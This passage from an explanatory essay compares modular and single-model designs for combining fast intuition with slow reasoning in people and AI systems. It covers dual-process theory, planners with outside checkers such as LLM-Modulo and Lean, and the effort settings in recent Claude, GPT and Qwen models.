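The network's judgement can be wrong most of the time without harming the result, because a bad suggestion only wastes computation and Lean rejects false proofs. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so people translated the Olympiad problems by hand. A model that writes a proof in ordinary language, as OpenAI's apparently did for the unit distance problem, has no proof checker to catch its mistakes.

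## Separate modules or one model with two modes

In AlphaProof, a neural network suggests proof steps and Lean checks them. A reasoning model uses one network to write the next step and to detect errors in earlier steps. If a general-purpose system needs both fast judgement and explicit reasoning, engineers could build a separate part for each or train one part to do both.

### What makes a part separate

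Jerry Fodor gave the standard account of separate mental parts, which he called modules, in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features that he thought modules mostly share. Among other things, a module deals with a narrow subject, runs automatically, takes half a second or less, gives simple outputs, and hides its intermediate results from the rest of the mind. It also has its own brain circuitry, breaks down in its own way, and develops on a regular schedule.

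The ninth feature, encapsulation, is the most important. While a module is working, it can use only its input and its own stored information, whatever else the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because their arrowheads point in different directions. They still look unequal after you measure them, because the visual system can't use what you learned.

Encapsulation comes in degrees. When researchers replaced the first sound of a word with a cough, listeners heard "wheel" in a sentence about an axle and "peel" in a sentence about an orange. So hearing, one of Fodor's main examples, seems to draw on at least some knowledge of what the sentence is about.

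A mode is a way of running the same parts, usually for longer. A language model can answer "not prime" at once or write out twenty divisions first, using the same parameters. When it rereads its working, it relies on the same knowledge, with the same gaps, that produced the working. Lean, a proof checker, is much closer to a separate module. It checks a proof against its own rules, and the network's confidence in the proof can't change the result.

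Fodor thought that perception and language were fast, modular processes, closed to most of a person's beliefs. He thought that slower, general reasoning was not modular, because any belief might bear on any other. AlphaProof reverses this arrangement, because its closed part is the one that follows explicit rules.

### Two types of thinking in people

People can do both kinds of thinking, but defenders of dual-process theory now avoid implying that the brain has one part for each. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) replaced the names System 1 and System 2 with Type 1 and Type 2 processes, because the old names falsely suggest that the brain contains just two systems. They think many different systems produce Type 1 processes.

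They also shortened the definition. It centers on working memory, which holds a few things in mind while a person uses them.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Doesn't need working memory; runs by itself once something triggers it | Needs working memory; can keep an imagined situation apart from the real one |
| Common but not necessary | Fast, parallel, unconscious, biased | Slow, serial, conscious, correct |

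Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that the features on such lists don't reliably occur together. Evans and Stanovich agree, but reply that this matters only if every feature is necessary. Under their definition, Type 2 can produce a fast answer and Type 1 can produce a correct one.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, renewed the objection and called the framework internally incoherent. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes their argument that this first answer is uncontrollable, because no experiment has made people think of a different one, but also intentional, because it occurs only to someone trying to solve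 the puzzle. The usual lists put "intentional" and "uncontrollable" in opposite columns.

In *The Insidious Number Two*, Pennycook and colleagues (2018) replied that present-day theorists had already rejected the view being criticized. That is true of Evans and Stanovich, but less true of AI researchers who assume that a fast answer must also be automatic and biased.

The shorter definition gives weaker support to the idea of separate parts. Evans and Stanovich still hold that the two types of process involve distinct systems in the brain. In their model, Type 1 supplies a default answer, and Type 2 may intervene. The commentary *Only One?* (2013) describes this model as similar to the single-process theory that Evans and Stanovich oppose.

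### Correct answers without deliberation

Many dual-process accounts assume that on problems like the bat and ball, only slow thought can produce the correct answer. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews the evidence against this. In one problem, people choose between two trays and win a prize if they draw a red marble. The small tray has 1 red marble out of 10, and the large one has 9 out of 100. The small tray is better (10% against 9%), but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles.

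In two-response studies, people first answer such problems under time pressure, often while memorising something else, and then answer again without a time limit. Most of those who ended up with the correct answer had already given it the first time. If the correct answer needed deliberation, they should usually have started with the wrong one. De Neys also cites a large study by Lawson and colleagues in which preventing deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%.

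People in these studies may have deliberated somewhat in the time they had, but the results usually stayed the same when the researchers made the conditions harder. De Neys suggests that years of practice with fractions have made the correct answer automatic, much as distillation does for a network. The results are evidence about which answers fast thinking can reach, but De Neys points out that they don't settle whether fast and slow thinking differ in kind.

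The choice between separate modules and one model matters for deciding when to switch between fast and slow thinking, a problem any system with both has to solve. If only slow thinking can find the correct answer, a person can't tell that her first answer conflicts with it until she has done the slow thinking. A third system that compared the two answers would also have to wait for the slow one. Running both all the time would waste the effort that fast thinking is supposed to save.

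De Neys concludes that the decision to deliberate must itself be fast, and that a conflict between fast answers triggers it. If *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the strengths of two competing intuitions, from 0 to 1, the uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

Deliberation starts when *U* rises above a threshold. It then strengthens or weakens the intuitions, and stops when *U* falls below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, someone whose intuitions for "10 cents" and "5 cents" have strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 has a *U* of 0.9, so she deliberates. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, her *U* is 0.3, and she answers "10 cents" without deliberating. On this model, people are least likely to check a wrong intuition when it is strong.

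### Designs with separate parts

In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), Paul Smolensky divided the mind into two parts. A "conscious rule interpreter" takes rules that people can put into words and follows them one at a time, as a beginner follows instructions. An "intuitive processor" handles perception, fluent speech and the expert's sense of what to do. Smolensky thought that one kind of network could do both jobs, although the names suggest two modules. A network that has learned a language can store a rule as a sentence, recall it when the situation fits, and act on it. A language model that reads back its own written steps works in a similar way.

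Smolensky also argued that a system can obey rules without containing them. His example was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current if a resistance goes up. Like the networks Hinton described, it settled into the state that best satisfied many weak constraints. With a well-posed question and unlimited time to settle, its answers would always agree with Ohm's law, although nobody had stored the law in it.

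Yann LeCun, then at Meta, divided the work among more parts in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts the effects of actions, a cost module scores the predicted results, and an actor proposes actions. In Mode-1, the actor goes directly from the perceived state to an action. In Mode-2, it proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts their effects, and the actor revises the sequence to lower the cost. The system carries out the first action or two and then plans again. The actor can then learn from these plans to choose the same actions directly in Mode-1. The design has separate modules as well as two modes, which share the perception module and the actor.

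Meta tested part of this idea in 2025 with a robot arm. Its V-JEPA 2 system learned a world model from video, including less than 62 hours from robots, and chose actions by predicting which would bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65% to 80% of the time. Octo, a model that outputs actions directly, succeeded 10% to 15% of the time. The two systems also differed in their training and networks, so planning may not explain the whole gap. Planning was slow, taking about 16 seconds per action.

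IBM researchers including Francesca Rossi designed SOFAI, a system in which a separate controller chooses between fast and slow solvers. The fast solvers answer every problem from past experience and give a confidence level for each answer. The controller then quickly checks this confidence and the solver's record against a threshold. If the answer fails the check, the controller estimates whether a better answer would justify the time the slow solver needs, and runs the slow solver only if so.

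Researchers found that an agent crossing a grid while avoiding penalties made better decisions with fewer resources when it combined the fast and slow solvers than when it used either kind alone. The agent relied mostly on the slow solver at first and used the fast one more as it gained experience. Such experience is easy to record on a small grid because similar situations recur constantly. A controller for a general-purpose system would often have to assess problems unlike any in its records.

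Subbarao Kambhampati's group proposed the sharpest separation, in a design called LLM-Modulo (2024). It treats the language model as something like System 1, a source of plausible suggestions that may be wrong. The model writes a plan, and a set of outside checkers tests it. One might check that each action is possible at its point in the plan, and another that the plan stays within budget. A program collects the errors they find and sends them back to the model, which tries again until a plan passes every check or the attempts run out.

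With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a checker that rejects bad plans, GPT-4 solved 82% of block-stacking problems and 70% of delivery problems. On a travel-planning benchmark, the method raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 4.4% to about 20%. But when the researchers disguised the block-stacking problems with meaningless names, GPT-4 solved only about 10%, even with feedback. The method still depends on the model to come up with a good plan.

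### One model that can think for longer

Anthropic instead built both modes into one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. It could answer directly or write a long chain of thought first. The company compared this to people using one brain for both quick answers and longer thought. Users chose when to turn on extended thinking and could limit its length. Extended thinking raised the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 23.3% to 61.3%, but its score on following instructions rose only from 90.8% to 93.2%.

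OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, combined separate models instead. A router sent each message to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the topic, the apparent difficulty, and whether the user had asked it to think hard. OpenAI trained the router partly on data about when users switched models themselves. According to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%. He also said the router had failed for part of the first full day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". In December 2025, OpenAI stopped routing free users' messages automatically and gave them the fast model by default.

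By late 2026, the leading developers mostly offered models that vary how much they think. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, a single conversation with Claude can contain some answers with a chain of thought and some without. Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at the lowest effort setting and always thinks, with no limit on depth, at the highest. Users can also influence whether Claude thinks by adding a request such as "Please think hard before responding", though the exact wording can matter.

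According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can turn reasoning off in the smaller, cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not in the larger, stronger ones, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. They can also raise the reasoning effort mid-conversation for a difficult request and lower it afterwards. Google introduced a similar setting with Gemini 3. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) explains that this setting controls the maximum depth of the model's thinking. Google Cloud says the model adjusts its thinking to the prompt by default.

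According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, "effort" now affects thinking, but also how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it continues before checking with the user. A higher setting can therefore involve running tests, which depend on programs outside the model. So these products use a single model to choose how long to think, but they often rely on separate parts to do the work.

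### What merging the modes costs

Alibaba's Qwen3 provides rare evidence of what happens when developers merge the modes. The company first trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason, then trained it on a mixture of examples with and without a chain of thought so that a short command could switch between the two modes. The last stage was reinforcement learning on a wide range of general tasks. The table shows the model's scores in thinking mode after each stage.

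| Test | Reasoning only | After merging | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

Merging lowered the mathematics score by 1.9 points, which is less than one problem in the 30-problem competition. The Qwen team suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the lower score to make the model more versatile. The last stage also trained the model to follow the switch more reliably, raising its score on a test of this skill from 88.7 to 98.9.

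In July 2025, the team changed its mind and released separate models to get the best quality from each. On the 2025 competition, the largest thinking model rose from 81.5% to 92.3%, and the largest non-thinking model from 24.7% to 70.3%. These gains may not be due to separation alone, because the new models had also had further training. The non-thinking model could also write out its working as part of the answer, so its higher score doesn't show that a single pass had improved by that much.

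DeepSeek merged its modes a month later without an obvious drop in performance. In thinking mode, its V3.1 scored 88.4% on the same competition, against 87.5% for the latest version of R1, a separate reasoning model. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 80.1% against R1's 81.0%. Neither company held everything else constant, so their results can't isolate the effect of merging, but they suggest that the loss in performance is small enough for other changes in training to outweigh it.

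### Knowing when to think

A model that sets its own effort faces the switching problem De Neys describes. It has to estimate how hard a question is before it has worked out the answer. IBM's controller relies on past results, GPT-5's router learned partly from users' choices, and Claude relies on its own reading of the request. In each case, the decision to reason explicitly depends on a fast judgement.

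Early reasoning models were bad at matching the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. Xingyu Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that when they asked Alibaba's QwQ for the sum of 2 and 3, it worked out the answer 13 times in one response. The reasoning models that Apple tested made the opposite mistake, writing less as the puzzles became too hard for them.

Training can improve a model's judgement about when to reason at length. Thinkless, a 2025 method by Gongfan Fang and colleagues, trained a small model to begin each response with a marker for either a short answer or a long chain of thought. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, and rewarded correct short answers slightly more. The model used long chains 50% to 90% less often on several sets of mathematics problems, but kept using them on the hardest competition questions. This is good evidence that one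 network can learn to choose its mode, at least when problems come from a familiar field and a program can check the answers.

It is harder to tell how well the latest models judge this in general. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which could come from better judgement or from more capable networks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* normally gives scores at the highest effort setting, but two come from lower settings, including the model's 41.3% on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but the highest setting may have done no better or taken too long. Anthropic advises developers to measure how less thinking affects results on their own tasks before relying on it.

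Strong but wrong intuitions will probably remain the hardest case. If a model wrongly assigns a high probability to 391 being prime, nothing triggers a check for divisors, whether a router, a controller or the model itself decides when to check.

### What an outside checker adds

More thinking gives a model more chances to find a mistake, but the model still has to recognise it. Suppose a model's first answer is right 40% of the time. When it checks its own work, it accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and it tries again whenever it rejects an answer. Out of every 100 attempts, it accepts 36 right answers and 36 wrong ones, so the answer it finally accepts has a 50% chance of being right, however many times it tries.

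If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, a model can make several attempts without any errors getting through. Five independent attempts have a 92% chance of including a correct answer. But a model's attempts are often not independent. On the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, models kept making the same mistake, and no checker can select a correct answer that the model never produces.

In 2023, Kaya Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues compared GPT-4's checking of its own answers with checking by an outside program. The task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. GPT-4 solved 16% of the problems at the first attempt. When it criticised and revised its own answers, it solved almost none, partly because it rejected correct ones. With the outside program checking, it solved about 40%. Telling the model exactly what was wrong helped little more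 than telling it to try again, so most of the benefit came from reliably stopping at a correct answer.

Models have become much better at checking themselves since then, and long chains of thought contain many successful corrections. But when Kambhampati's group gave OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, unsolvable block-stacking problems, it recognised only 27% of them as impossible. In 54% of cases, it produced a complete plan that could not work. An outside checker would have rejected all of those plans, though it could not have shown that the problems were unsolvable.

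Later models still gain from outside programs. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely solved the longer hidden-function problems unless it could run code, though the program helped by doing the calculation as well as checking it. However, if Bubeck is right that the model found the unit distance proof without Lean, one network can evidently check a long argument well enough to succeed. A reader who wants to know that the proof is correct still needs a check that doesn't depend on the same network.

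Most everyday questions have no such checker. In the travel-planning tests, a program could confirm that a trip stayed within budget, but not that the traveller would enjoy it. Kambhampati's design leaves style and preference to less strict critics, which can themselves be language models.
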